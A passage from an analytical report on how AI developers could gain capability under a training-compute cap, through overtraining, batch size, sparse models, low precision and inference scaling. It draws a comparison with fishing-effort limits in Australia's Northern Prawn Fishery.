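Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, parameters times training tokens (N × D) can be at most 1.67 × 10²³. The formula predicts the lowest loss, 1.960 (1.8172 + 0.0731 + 0.0695), at 96 billion parameters and 1.74 trillion tokens. With a quarter of the parameters and four times the tokens, it predicts a loss of 1.977 (1.8172 + 0.1183 + 0.0418).

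| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss | FLOP a best-sized model needs for this loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 billion | 1.74 trillion | 18 | 1.960 | 10 × 10²³ |
| 48 billion | 3.5 trillion | 73 | 1.964 | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| 24 billion | 7.0 trillion | 290 | 1.977 | 5.2 × 10²³ |
| 9.6 billion | 17.4 trillion | 1,800 | 2.010 | 1.8 × 10²³ |

Quartering the size raises the loss by less than 1%, to 1.977, but a model of the best size could reach that loss with 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Measured by loss, the smaller model therefore wastes almost half its training compute. The small increase in loss corresponds to so much compute because no amount of training removes the first 1.8172 of the loss, and the rest falls slowly as compute grows. Halving the size wastes only about 16% of the compute.

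These figures extrapolate from much smaller runs, and the constants are uncertain. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fitted the formula to 217 of the Chinchilla runs, all below 10²¹ FLOP, and got exponents of 0.35 for parameters and 0.46 for tokens. With those constants, the best model size at 10²⁴ FLOP would be about 170 billion parameters, and the 24-billion-parameter model would only match an optimally sized model trained with about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

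### Overtraining

Developers accept this waste because smaller models take less compute to run. To reach a loss of 1.977, a developer without a cap could train a 69-billion-parameter model with 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP or a 24-billion-parameter model with 10²⁴. At 2 FLOP per parameter, the smaller model saves about 89 billion FLOP on each token it processes. After 5.4 trillion tokens, this saving equals the extra training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss at a fixed training budget.

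Popular models are trained on far more tokens per parameter than the rule recommends. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, about 290 per parameter, and Google trained the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on 8 trillion, about 890 per parameter (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026, *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*).

Ruiloba Portilla found that the ratio of models' actual sizes to their optimal sizes under the Chinchilla law was falling by 42% a year, or halving about every 15 months. For sparse models, the ratio includes only the parameters used on each token, so the growing use of sparse models may explain some of the decline.

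A binding cap gives developers a reason to reverse the trend toward overtraining small models. Without a cap, overtraining only adds to the training bill, but at the cap it uses FLOP that could have gone toward a better model. A developer who wanted the best single answer could go back from 24 billion parameters to 96 billion and gain as much as if the cap had risen 1.9-fold. The larger model would train on a quarter as much text but need four times the compute per token at inference, so inference compute would replace training compute. An index based on overtrained models would miss this potential gain, because developers chose those models partly for their low running costs.

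The answer changes if the model gets many attempts at each question. Roberts and colleagues gave every model the same inference budget, so a model half the size got twice as many attempts. They counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

They fitted this relation and the Chinchilla law together to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They also compared actual models, each trained with 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. On simple reasoning questions, an overtrained model with 37 million parameters solved 57.9% with about 27 attempts, while the 901-million-parameter model favoured by the Chinchilla law solved 18.4% with about one attempt.

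The small, overtrained models scored higher on all eight tests, though both kinds of model solved fewer than 0.2% of the problems in a set of easy science questions. Counting any correct attempt as a success assumes that someone can recognise the correct answer, which is realistic for much of mathematics and programming but not for most writing. Fine-tuning somewhat reduced the advantage of overtraining, in line with earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune. Roberts and colleagues haven't yet tested their predictions on large models.

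The best combination of model size, training length and sparsity under a cap depends on how the developer will use the model and on how much inference compute it takes to replace a given amount of training compute. If developers train smaller models so that they can run more attempts at inference, a capability index based on loss could fall even though the whole system improves.

It isn't clear how far a model can shrink. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that the practical limit is about 30% of the best size, and experiments that reached 10,000 tokens per parameter without harming the loss. Other research he cites found a size below which models never learn rare, complex tasks, even with unlimited data, because common tasks take up their capacity. Such a failure could easily go unnoticed in the average loss. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, the 24-billion-parameter model's loss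 would not fall below 1.936 even with unlimited text. A model of the best size could reach that loss with about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Smaller batches over more months

Training adjusts a model's parameters once for each batch of text, and each adjustment is called a step. The adjustment from a very small batch is mostly noise, while much of the text in a very large batch is redundant. Developers use large batches anyway because they can split the work across thousands of chips and finish the run sooner.

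McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described the trade-off with a simple relation:

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

S is the number of steps needed to reach a given performance and E is the number of training examples, which for a language model can be measured in tokens. S_min and E_min are the smallest numbers that could ever be enough. The critical batch size, B_crit, is E_min divided by S_min. For a batch of size B, the relation becomes:

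E = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

S = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum number of tokens and twice the minimum number of steps. At a tenth of that size, it needs 1.1 times the minimum tokens and 11 times the minimum steps. FLOP are proportional to tokens, so the smaller batch saves 45% of the FLOP but takes 5.5 times as many steps. If a tenth as many chips handle each smaller step in the same time, a three-month run would take more than sixteen months.

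Training with a smaller batch takes longer but uses less compute, and neither a FLOP cap nor a fixed-recipe index counts the extra time. Shrinking the batch can save at most half the FLOP used at the critical batch size. A run already at a tenth of the critical size could save only another 9%.

Recent studies suggest that the limit comes sooner. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models for *Power Lines* and found that the relation fits well except for very small batches, which make the model worse. A model with 610 million parameters had its lowest loss, 2.563, with batches of 252 text sequences. The loss rose to 2.592 with batches of 1,008 and to 2.579 with batches of 63. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) similarly found that models that generate text by a different method never reached a given loss when the batch size was too small.

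*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) points out that the 2018 relation implies a best batch size of one, which is wrong for AdamW, the method most developers use to update parameters. In the runs Schaipp analysed, the best batch size grew roughly as the number of tokens to the power of 0.57 and didn't depend on model size. The largest batch size that wasted no more than 5% of compute was about four times the smallest.

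*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found even less to gain in a run of 10.4 billion tokens, where the lowest achievable loss differed by at most 0.004 across batch sizes from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues' formula equates a difference of 0.004 at that scale to about 2% of the run's tokens.

How much compute a large run could still save depends on its current batch size. Bergsma and colleagues found that a rule DeepSeek published in 2024 generally gives a batch between the best and the critical size, so a developer following it could save some compute, but less than half. For the 4.5 trillion tokens that a model like DeepSeek-V3 could process under MIRI's cap, DeepSeek's rule gives a batch of about 44 million tokens and Schaipp's formula gives about 10 million. If Schaipp's formula holds at that scale, which is uncertain,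 DeepSeek's rule would waste more than 5% of the compute. A saving of 5% to 30% seems a reasonable guess for many large runs, but no public survey of their batch sizes exists to check it against.

Some developers may have less compute to save by using smaller batches than they think. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, restarted partly trained models with different batch sizes to see which sizes hurt training. They found that a common shortcut for estimating the critical batch size, which OpenAI mentioned in its GPT-3 report, gave values several orders of magnitude too low. A developer who relied on it might already be using very small batches.

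Merrill and colleagues also found that the critical batch size starts near zero, rises quickly, and then levels off. They therefore trained a model with 1 billion parameters on small batches at first and larger ones later. This took 43% fewer steps than the original run and gave a slightly lower loss. The method saves time rather than FLOP, so it would help a developer who is short of time more than one limited by the compute cap.

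Developers in a hurry have another reason to overtrain. The critical batch size grows with the amount of text, so a small model trained on a lot of text can make good use of more chips at once. When Bergsma and colleagues used large batches, models with 266 million parameters trained on 80 tokens per parameter needed fewer FLOP and less time than models with 610 million parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter. A developer with more time and less compute would have less reason to overtrain in this way.

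### Sparse models use memory in place of compute

In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers consist of many blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 is built this way, so it uses only a small share of its parameters on any one token. The rest, which store knowledge that other tokens may need, take up memory but add almost nothing to the FLOP count.

*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the gain by training more than 300 models at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. In one set of experiments, the researchers kept the computation per token fixed and raised the number of experts from 2 to 256. The loss kept falling up to the sparsest model, which used 0.8% of its experts at a time.

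A sparse model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active on each token, did slightly better on benchmarks than an ordinary, dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens. Training the sparse model took about 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, compared with 3.7 × 10²² for the dense model. The developer therefore used about a seventh of the compute, but had to store almost three times as many parameters.

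Other estimates are lower. Tian and colleagues note that DeepSeekMoE, an earlier model with 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters active, performed about as well as a dense model with 7 billion, a gain of about 2.5-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts the gain at about twofold, or perhaps threefold for the more refined design of DeepSeek-V3. Part of the difference may be that the Ant Group model is much sparser, using 5% of its parameters on each token, compared with 18% for DeepSeekMoE.

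The gain may also depend on scale. Tian and colleagues found that it grew with the training budget. If that holds, a cap that keeps runs small would also keep the gain smaller. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) argues that under some conditions adding experts mainly changes the constants in the scaling law, not its exponents, in which case the advantage would stay about the same at every scale. The seven-to-one comparison can't show which is right for a run at MIRI's proposed cap, because even its dense model used less than 4% of the FLOP the cap allows.

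Sparse models also need more text than dense ones. Extrapolating Tian and colleagues' formulas to 10²⁴ FLOP gives about 3.1 trillion tokens for the best sparse model and 1.5 trillion for the best dense one. Training a sparse model on many tokens per active parameter can therefore be the best choice even if inference costs are ignored.

Further sparsity brings diminishing gains, and some skills may stop improving before the loss does. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that extra experts help models memorise facts, but that reasoning depends on how much computation the model does per token. Among models with the same pre-training loss, those that used more experts per token reasoned better. Reasoning was also best at around 20 training tokens per parameter and got worse at lower ratios.

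This could constrain developers under a cap. DeepSeek-V3 had about 22 training tokens for each of its 671 billion parameters. With the 4.5 trillion tokens that MIRI's cap would allow, it would have fewer than 7 per parameter. If the result holds for such large models and the ratio should include inactive parameters, a developer at the cap would do better with fewer experts. Measuring the gain from sparsity by loss would then overstate how much it helps with reasoning.

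Developers are still finding places to use sparse layers. Tian and colleagues found that making the first few layers dense had little effect on efficiency, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports replacing the dense early layers of DeepSeek-V3 with sparse ones, in which a fixed rule chooses the experts for each token.

### Lower precision cuts the cost but not the count

Computers can store and multiply numbers in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Numbers with fewer bits take less memory, and a chip designed for them can do more operations per second, but multiplying two 4-bit numbers is still one operation. If a compute cap counts all operations equally, lower precision makes a run faster and cheaper without allowing more training under the cap.

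Storing parameters in fewer bits can still help a developer at the cap indirectly, because the money saved can pay for better data and the memory saved can hold more experts. According to *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, about 13 billion of them active, and stores most of its experts at 4 bits per parameter and most other parameters at 8. The whole model would take up 568 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 142 gigabytes at 4.

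The saving depends on the hardware. The AMD chips in that study have no built-in 4-bit arithmetic, so they have to spend time unpacking the numbers first. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also points out that a parameter can't take up less than one bit, so going below 4 bits could save at most another factor of four in memory, even if the model still worked.

Low precision can also make an index too high. If a researcher measures efficiency by the cost of training a model to a given level, cheaper arithmetic looks like algorithmic progress, even though the model still needs as many FLOP. A regulator who lowered the cap to match would lower it too far, because cheaper arithmetic doesn't give developers at the cap more capability for the same FLOP.

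## Inference compute: capability bought after training

A cap on training compute doesn't limit how long a developer runs the finished model. On some tests, letting a model work longer on each question raises its score about as much as ten times more training compute would. The gain eventually levels off, sooner on some tasks than on others. The developer also pays for the extra compute every time someone uses the model this way.

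### How a finished model can use more compute

Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, divide the methods into sequential, parallel and hybrid.

Sequential methods let the model work longer on a single attempt, by writing out more steps of reasoning or revising an earlier answer. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the model can build on intermediate results and sometimes catch its own mistakes. Reasoning models have extra training in working this way. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that an ordinary model would need about ten times more training compute to match a reasoning model on certain science and mathematics tests.

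In parallel methods, the model makes many separate attempts and the developer selects one. As with synthetic data, selection is easiest when a computer can check the answers. Otherwise, the developer can take the most common answer if the answers are numbers, or have another model choose, though that model can choose the wrong attempt.

Hybrid methods branch out from promising partial answers. AlphaGo Zero's search works this way, and it greatly improved the play of a fixed network. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the program's final Elo rating as 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it, when the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Every additional 400 points of Elo multiplies the odds of winning by ten.

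An agent is a model that also uses tools, such as a code editor, and reacts to the results. It can start other agents to work on parts of a task, and a developer can run several agents on the same task at once. These systems use far more tokens than a chatbot does, but little compute compared with training. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters needs about 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to process 100 million tokens. This is less than a hundred-thousandth of MIRI's proposed cap, although the estimate excludes the compute used to attend to earlier tokens in long texts.

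### The equal-capability curve

An equal-capability curve joins all the combinations of training compute and inference compute per task that give the same score. When training compute is on the horizontal axis and inference compute is on the vertical axis, the curve's slope is the exchange rate, meaning how much more inference a developer needs to make up for a given cut in training.

The curve is roughly L-shaped. On the left it is almost vertical, because a model with too little training can't reach the score however much inference compute it uses. On the right it is almost flat, because even a very well-trained model has to read the question and write an answer, so further training saves little inference. Training and inference compute can replace each other only around the corner. The corner is rounded, whereas a square one would mean an elasticity of substitution of zero. Epoch AI says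 the range of useful substitution is often a few orders of magnitude.

In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI made an early estimate of how much inference compute it takes to replace training compute. They examined five techniques, including repeated attempts and step-by-step reasoning. Their rule of thumb, which Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats, was that each technique could reduce either training or inference compute by about one order of magnitude. Reducing training compute by that much took one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute.

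The rate at which inference compute could replace training compute varied by technique and task. A developer could match AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming system, with a tenth of the training compute by making more attempts at each problem, which took about thirty times as much inference compute. Where answers were easy to check and failed attempts did no harm, Villalobos and Atkinson thought a millionfold increase in inference compute could replace a thousandfold increase in training compute. They expected few economically important tasks to meet both conditions, but named hacking and chip design as possible exceptions. These estimates predate reasoning models, so they are mainly useful as a baseline.

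### What published test results show

Ruiloba Portilla repeated the exercise in August 2026 with newer models. The test runs were published by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and the training compute estimates came from Epoch AI. The four main tests were GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (questions from experts in many fields) and a test of reasoning about long documents. For each test, Ruiloba Portilla sorted the runs into eight bands by the number of tokens the models generated, then averaged the ten best scores in each band.

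Scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off. This is weaker evidence of a limit than it may seem, because each token band contains different models rather than the same models generating more tokens. Some of the models that generated the most tokens may have been inefficient.

Models with more training compute scored higher at any number of tokens. To reach 70% on GPQA-Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. These token counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, though Ruiloba Portilla reports 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25. Either figure falls within the 2023 range. On the long-document test, a similar step down in training compute required about one order of magnitude more tokens.

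Token counts don't measure compute directly, however, because compute per token depends on the model's size. Under the Chinchilla law, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would have roughly a third as many parameters, so each token would take about a third of the compute. Fourteen times the tokens would then take only about 4.5 times the FLOP. This adjustment is rough, because actual models don't follow the law closely and the training compute of most closed models is an estimate. But it suggests that replacing training with inference takes less compute than the token counts imply.

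A cleaner comparison uses OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which came out on the same day, though the larger model took about nine times as much compute to train. Ruiloba Portilla compared their scores at low and high reasoning effort on a range of benchmarks. The larger model generally scored higher at any given number of tokens, but which model gained more from extra reasoning depended on the benchmark. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the same proportional increase in tokens raised the larger model's score 5.15 times as much as the smaller one's, while on tau2-bench the smaller model gained more.

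The larger model tended to gain more from extra inference on the harder benchmarks, so a small model given more inference can fall further behind a large one given the same increase. Inference is therefore a poor substitute for training on the tasks that might worry a regulator most. This pattern comes from only one pair of models, each tested at two effort levels, and there is some contrary evidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2024 study in which smaller models with well-planned inference outperformed larger ones on difficult reasoning tasks. In such a comparison, the smaller models get more inference than the larger ones, whereas Ruiloba Portilla gave both models the same increase.

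To see whether the limits were changing over time, Ruiloba Portilla also grouped models by the half-year of their release. Newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens, and on most tests the number of tokens at which scores peaked generally grew. Returns diminished in every period, with no consistent trend in how much each further increase in tokens raised scores. The data were too sparse to show whether the exchange rate was changing, and they didn't cover repeated attempts.

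### Does inference undermine a training cap?

Ord argues that inference threatens any rule based on training compute. In Ord's example, someone takes a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, gives it 10,000 times more inference, and gets the performance of a model trained with 10²⁷. This is close to a rule of thumb from the same essay:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × extra orders of inference

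Increasing inference compute by four orders of magnitude is equivalent to adding 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute, which takes a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to the equivalent of about 6 × 10²⁶. Ord thinks the threat would come first from people who scale up inference by a very large factor, perhaps 100,000, on a few important tasks.

Ruiloba Portilla replies that training compute still limits what inference can add, because performance levels off. Ruiloba Portilla and Ord agree on the exchange rate. Ord's example implies that four orders of magnitude of inference compute would replace three of training compute. At 1.4 orders of inference for each order of training, they would replace 2.9, and at 1.16 they would replace 3.4. The two disagree about how far anyone can continue at that rate before performance levels off.

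Ord accepts that many techniques reach a plateau, but he expects researchers to keep pushing it back. He points out that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't show that any single model can make good use of 10,000 times more compute.

A model's ability to use long reasoning also depends on its training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) says that reinforcement learning lets a model do some tasks it couldn't do before with any amount of inference, largely by teaching it to use longer outputs well. A cap on total training compute includes that reinforcement learning. Ord has estimated that matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, which would require a lot of training compute. Epoch AI doubts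 the figure because it comes mainly from reading slopes off two OpenAI charts with no numbers on the compute axis, and because better algorithms have probably made reinforcement learning more efficient since.

In the later version of the argument, Ord says that regulators needn't abandon compute thresholds. Models with more training compute also benefit from inference compute, so the most capable models will probably still be the ones with the largest training runs. This is a good defence of a threshold, but it supports a cap less well, because inference could make every model more capable without changing how they rank.

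### Larger token budgets in 2026

The best evidence on how far the gains continue comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models on five benchmarks with much larger token budgets than testers usually allow. The models could submit as many answers as they liked, and a task counted as solved if any answer was correct. (HealthBench instead uses a points scale.)

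The gains below are averages over the six models. The last column, calculated from the others, puts them on a common scale.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
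| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain looks small only because the token budget barely increased, and all six models were still improving when they reached the token limit. On HealthBench, 625 times more tokens made almost no difference. The first and third gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems.

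On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when the researchers told them whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they didn't. Someone with a real question usually can't provide that feedback, and would also have to pick one of the model's submitted answers. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer from the runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks.

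Cybersecurity gives the clearest case of continuing gains. All ten models that AISI tested on short hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the exercises needed at least 10 million tokens before any model solved them. In an earlier analysis, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that people often misread graphs that plot performance against compute on a logarithmic scale. A straight line on such a graph looks like steady progress, but each further gain of the same size requires a multiple of the compute used for the one before.

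Some of the gain may reflect the size of the tasks. AISI found that tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens, from thousands for a one-minute task to billions for a week's work. One simulated attack on a company network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that only a rise in cost relative to what a person would charge should count as inference scaling. On that view, if a model runs out of tokens halfway through a long job, a larger budget lets it finish work it could already do.

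More tokens don't always close the gap between models. In the same simulated attack, AISI found that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32, then stalled, although each could use 100 million tokens. AISI's results don't show how much of that gap comes from training compute. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, mainly because they could solve harder tasks and solved them more reliably. This fits the view that training determines how much a model can gain from inference, though newer models differ in data and methods as well as compute.

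*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) found a similar limit in agents tasked with improving other models through post-training. On simple school mathematics, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On harder tasks, the agents kept refining their initial strategy and didn't find a better one.

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, tested this on problems with no known best solution, such as packing shapes tightly or making code run faster. They gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on each of fourteen problems and compared them with simply starting afresh many times and keeping the best result. If one person makes n independent attempts and another makes m, the odds that the first has the best one are n to m. Making ten times as many attempts therefore adds 400 Elo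 points on any problem.

Several agents beat that rate at first because they learned from their earlier attempts. At the largest budgets, all four had fallen below it in the combined results but were still improving. Elo records only which solution is better, not by how much, so it can rise steadily even when the improvements are tiny. These results are therefore compatible with a plateau in the underlying scores.

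How a developer divides the tokens also matters. On one packing problem, three sessions that shared 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 82% of the time, and beat ten short sessions by 355 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits to an approach early and then struggles to leave it. In a contest that Liu and colleagues recreated, the top ten human programmers didn't slow down in the same way and overtook the agents after a few days.

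### One trained model, many levels of capability

Effective compute, A × C, gives a trained model a single value because the formula includes nothing that happens after training. But AISI estimates that with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best models could succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that would take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rises to about 14 hours. The parameters and training FLOP are the same in both cases, so an index has to specify a token budget for its value to be meaningful.

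The token budget also affects how fast capability seems to grow. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend in task length was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A fixed-recipe index leaves out the additional growth because it keeps the smaller, base-year budget. A residual index includes only as much inference as testers happened to allow.

A single factor for inference wouldn't solve the problem, because the exchange rate depends on the task. A factor based on GPQA-Diamond would be far too high for HealthBench. It might be too low for hacking, where a program can check whether an attack has worked and where AISI's models hadn't reached their limit.

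A developer also trains a model once but needs inference compute every time the model is used. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP uses 10¹⁶ FLOP on each task, a figure invented for illustration, and a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP needs 14 times as much to do equally well. The smaller training run saves 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but each task uses an extra 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the saving is gone after about 70 million tasks. A company with many customers would reach that number quickly and would rather train the larger model. If a cap prevents this, the company has to pay for the extra inference or offer its customers less.

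Someone with only a few important tasks may hardly notice the cost of extra inference. Ord gives the example of a person seeking information about chemical or biological weapons, who would need high performance only a handful of times. Wide deployment is limited by the supply of chips. If each task takes 100 times more inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. A capped model could therefore be highly capable in a laboratory long before it could be for millions of users, and an index with one value per model can't represent both levels of capability.

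The gap between these two situations narrows as inference gets cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis's combined index was falling by a median of 73-fold a year. The estimate depends heavily on the method. Weighting the trends by their precision gives 32,000-fold, mostly because of one early, expensive reasoning model. Dropping the score level that this model affects gives 27-fold.

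Epoch AI estimates a smaller fall in cost, of 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small distilled models do better on them than in general use.

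Part of the fall in cost comes from cheaper chips, which reduce the price of a task but not the FLOP it requires. Cheaper chips still let a developer under a cap offer long reasoning to more people. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for total computing capacity.

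## What happened when fishing effort and AI chips were rationed

No cap on training compute has taken effect, so there are no data on how developers respond to one. The closest evidence comes from other inputs that governments have rationed. Fisheries have the longest records. Regulators limited the number of boats, the size of engines or the days at sea, and crews improved whatever the rules did not limit. American export controls on AI chips resemble a compute cap more closely, but their effects are harder to isolate.

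### Longer nets on smaller boats

Fisheries managers often measure effort in boat-days. A boat-day catches more as boats improve, so managers also estimate fishing power, a boat's daily catch compared with that of a standard boat when fish are equally plentiful. Then:

effective effort = fishing power × boat-days

This is the same calculation as effective compute, with boat-days in place of FLOP and fishing power in place of A.

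Australia's Northern Prawn Fishery is one of the best documented cases. In 1984 the regulator began rationing boat size, using units that combined engine power and hull volume. Buybacks and compulsory cuts then reduced the number of units, and the fleet shrank from 216 trawlers to 132 by 1993. But owners could still lengthen the headrope, the rope along the top of a net's mouth. According to ABARE, the Australian government's agricultural and resource economics bureau, average headrope length grew through most of the 1990s while the number of units fell.

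Kompas, Nhu Che and Grafton (2003), in *Technical efficiency effects of input controls*, used records of individual boats from 1990 to 2000 to estimate the largest catch possible from a given set of inputs and how far each boat fell short of it. Boats with more of the rationed engine power and hull came closer to the maximum, while boats with longer headropes fell further short. In the banana prawn fishery, average efficiency dropped from 75.1% of the maximum in 1994 to 68.2% in 2000. The drop coincided with tighter limits. This doesn't prove that the limits caused it, but it is consistent with owners using longer nets as a poor substitute for bigger engines they couldn't lawfully have. A capped AI developer might similarly need more resources for each gain in capability and still do better than a forecast that assumes a fixed recipe.

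The regulator kept changing what it rationed. In 1987 it made boats tow two nets instead of four. Fishing power fell, but ABARE found that it recovered in only four years. In 2000 the regulator switched from rationing engines and hulls to rationing headropes. ABARE expected owners to respond with larger boats and engines, and later gear surveys show that engines did grow. *Revision of the Northern Prawn Trawl Fishery fishing power data series* (Parker, Deng and colleagues, 2023) reports that average engine power rose from 378 kilowatts in 2008 to 450 in 2022, and that the largest engine went from 495 to 691. Crews also switched to thinner netting, which probably creates less drag.

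The same fishery illustrates the fixed-recipe error. Before the regulator allowed four nets again in 2006, researchers calculated how much the extra nets would add to the catch, so that the regulator could shorten the permitted headrope to match. They estimated a gain of 19% to 26% if boats kept the same engine power and 10% to 16% if they kept the same trawling speed. If crews had already stretched their nets and raised their speed as far as they could, as many in the industry believed, the gain would be zero. The regulator cut the headrope allowance by 10% for boats that switched, enough to offset a gain of about 11%.

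By 2021, 96% of boats towed four nets, up from 28% in 2008. Engine power and speed had also changed, and Parker and colleagues think the extra catch was probably larger than the forecast. In their data, boats with four nets sweep 56% more seabed per second than boats with two. Some of that difference probably comes from the engines and netting. If it all came from the number of nets, the shift to four nets would have raised the fleet's average rate by 33%, but the measured rise from all causes was only 32%.

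### Better boats or more prawns?

Managers have to measure fishing power before they can adjust a limit for it. Carolyn Robins, a scientist at Australia's national research agency, CSIRO, measured the effect of satellite navigation on fishing power. A GPS receiver shows where the boat is, and a plotter records its track on a chart, so the crew can return to a productive patch or trawl close to a reef without snagging the net. The share of boats with GPS rose from 8% in 1988 to 99% in 1992.

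Robins compared the monthly catches of boats that fished the same area in the same month, allowing for differences in boat length and headrope length. GPS alone raised fishing power by 4%. GPS and a plotter together raised it by 7% in the skipper's first year with a plotter, 9% in the second and 12% from the third year on. For a fleet of 126 boats, a 12% gain is equivalent to adding 15 boats. The true gain was probably higher, because boats without GPS could follow boats that had it. Most of the crews' own guesses at the gain were between 10% and 40%.

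Crews would probably have bought GPS even without limits on boats and engines. An index that missed GPS would therefore mainly have a quality bias, whereas one that missed the longer nets of the 1990s would have a substitution bias. Most estimates of fishing power combine the two kinds of improvement, because there was no similar fleet without limits to compare against.

The model that managers now use for tiger prawns relates each boat's daily catch to the year, area, season, depth and a list of equipment. Differences between boats show how much the equipment helps, and the year effects show how prawn numbers changed. This works badly when nearly the whole fleet adopts a device quickly, and in this fishery adoption usually takes about three years. Catches then rise across the fleet, and the model can't separate the device's effect from an increase in prawns.

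The model's designers therefore fixed some effects in advance. They set the value of radar, autopilots and early echosounders after consulting the industry, and took the effect of engines and nets from a physical model of trawling. Parker and colleagues attribute about 70% of the measured increase in fishing power to these fixed effects. Earlier researchers who estimated the same effects from catches got lower estimates of fishing power.

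An improvement that isn't on the list raises catches without raising measured fishing power, so the model tends to overestimate the number of prawns. This error is dangerous because it makes the stock look healthier than it is. Similarly, an unmeasured input in AI makes a cap look tighter than it is.

Estimates for this one fleet disagree, even with decades of logbooks. Parker and colleagues find that its fishing power rose sixfold between 1970 and 2021, or about 3.6% a year. ABARE used an earlier series, labelled a high case, in which fishing power grew by more than 6.7% a year from 1970 to 1998, enough for a sixfold rise in those 28 years.

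Estimates for other fleets are mostly lower. Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly of the University of British Columbia combined more than 50 studies and found that fishing power rose by an average of about 2% a year, enough to double every 35 years. A separate review, *Technological development in fisheries management*, puts the average at 3.2%. *A database of mapped global fishing activity 1950–2017* gives 3.5% overall, with 1.4% for industrial fleets and 5% for small-scale ones.

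### How far a limit has to fall

Scherrer and Galbraith (2020), in *Regulation strength and technology creep play key roles in global long-term projections*, use this rule for a limit on effort:

permitted effort = target fishing mortality / catchability

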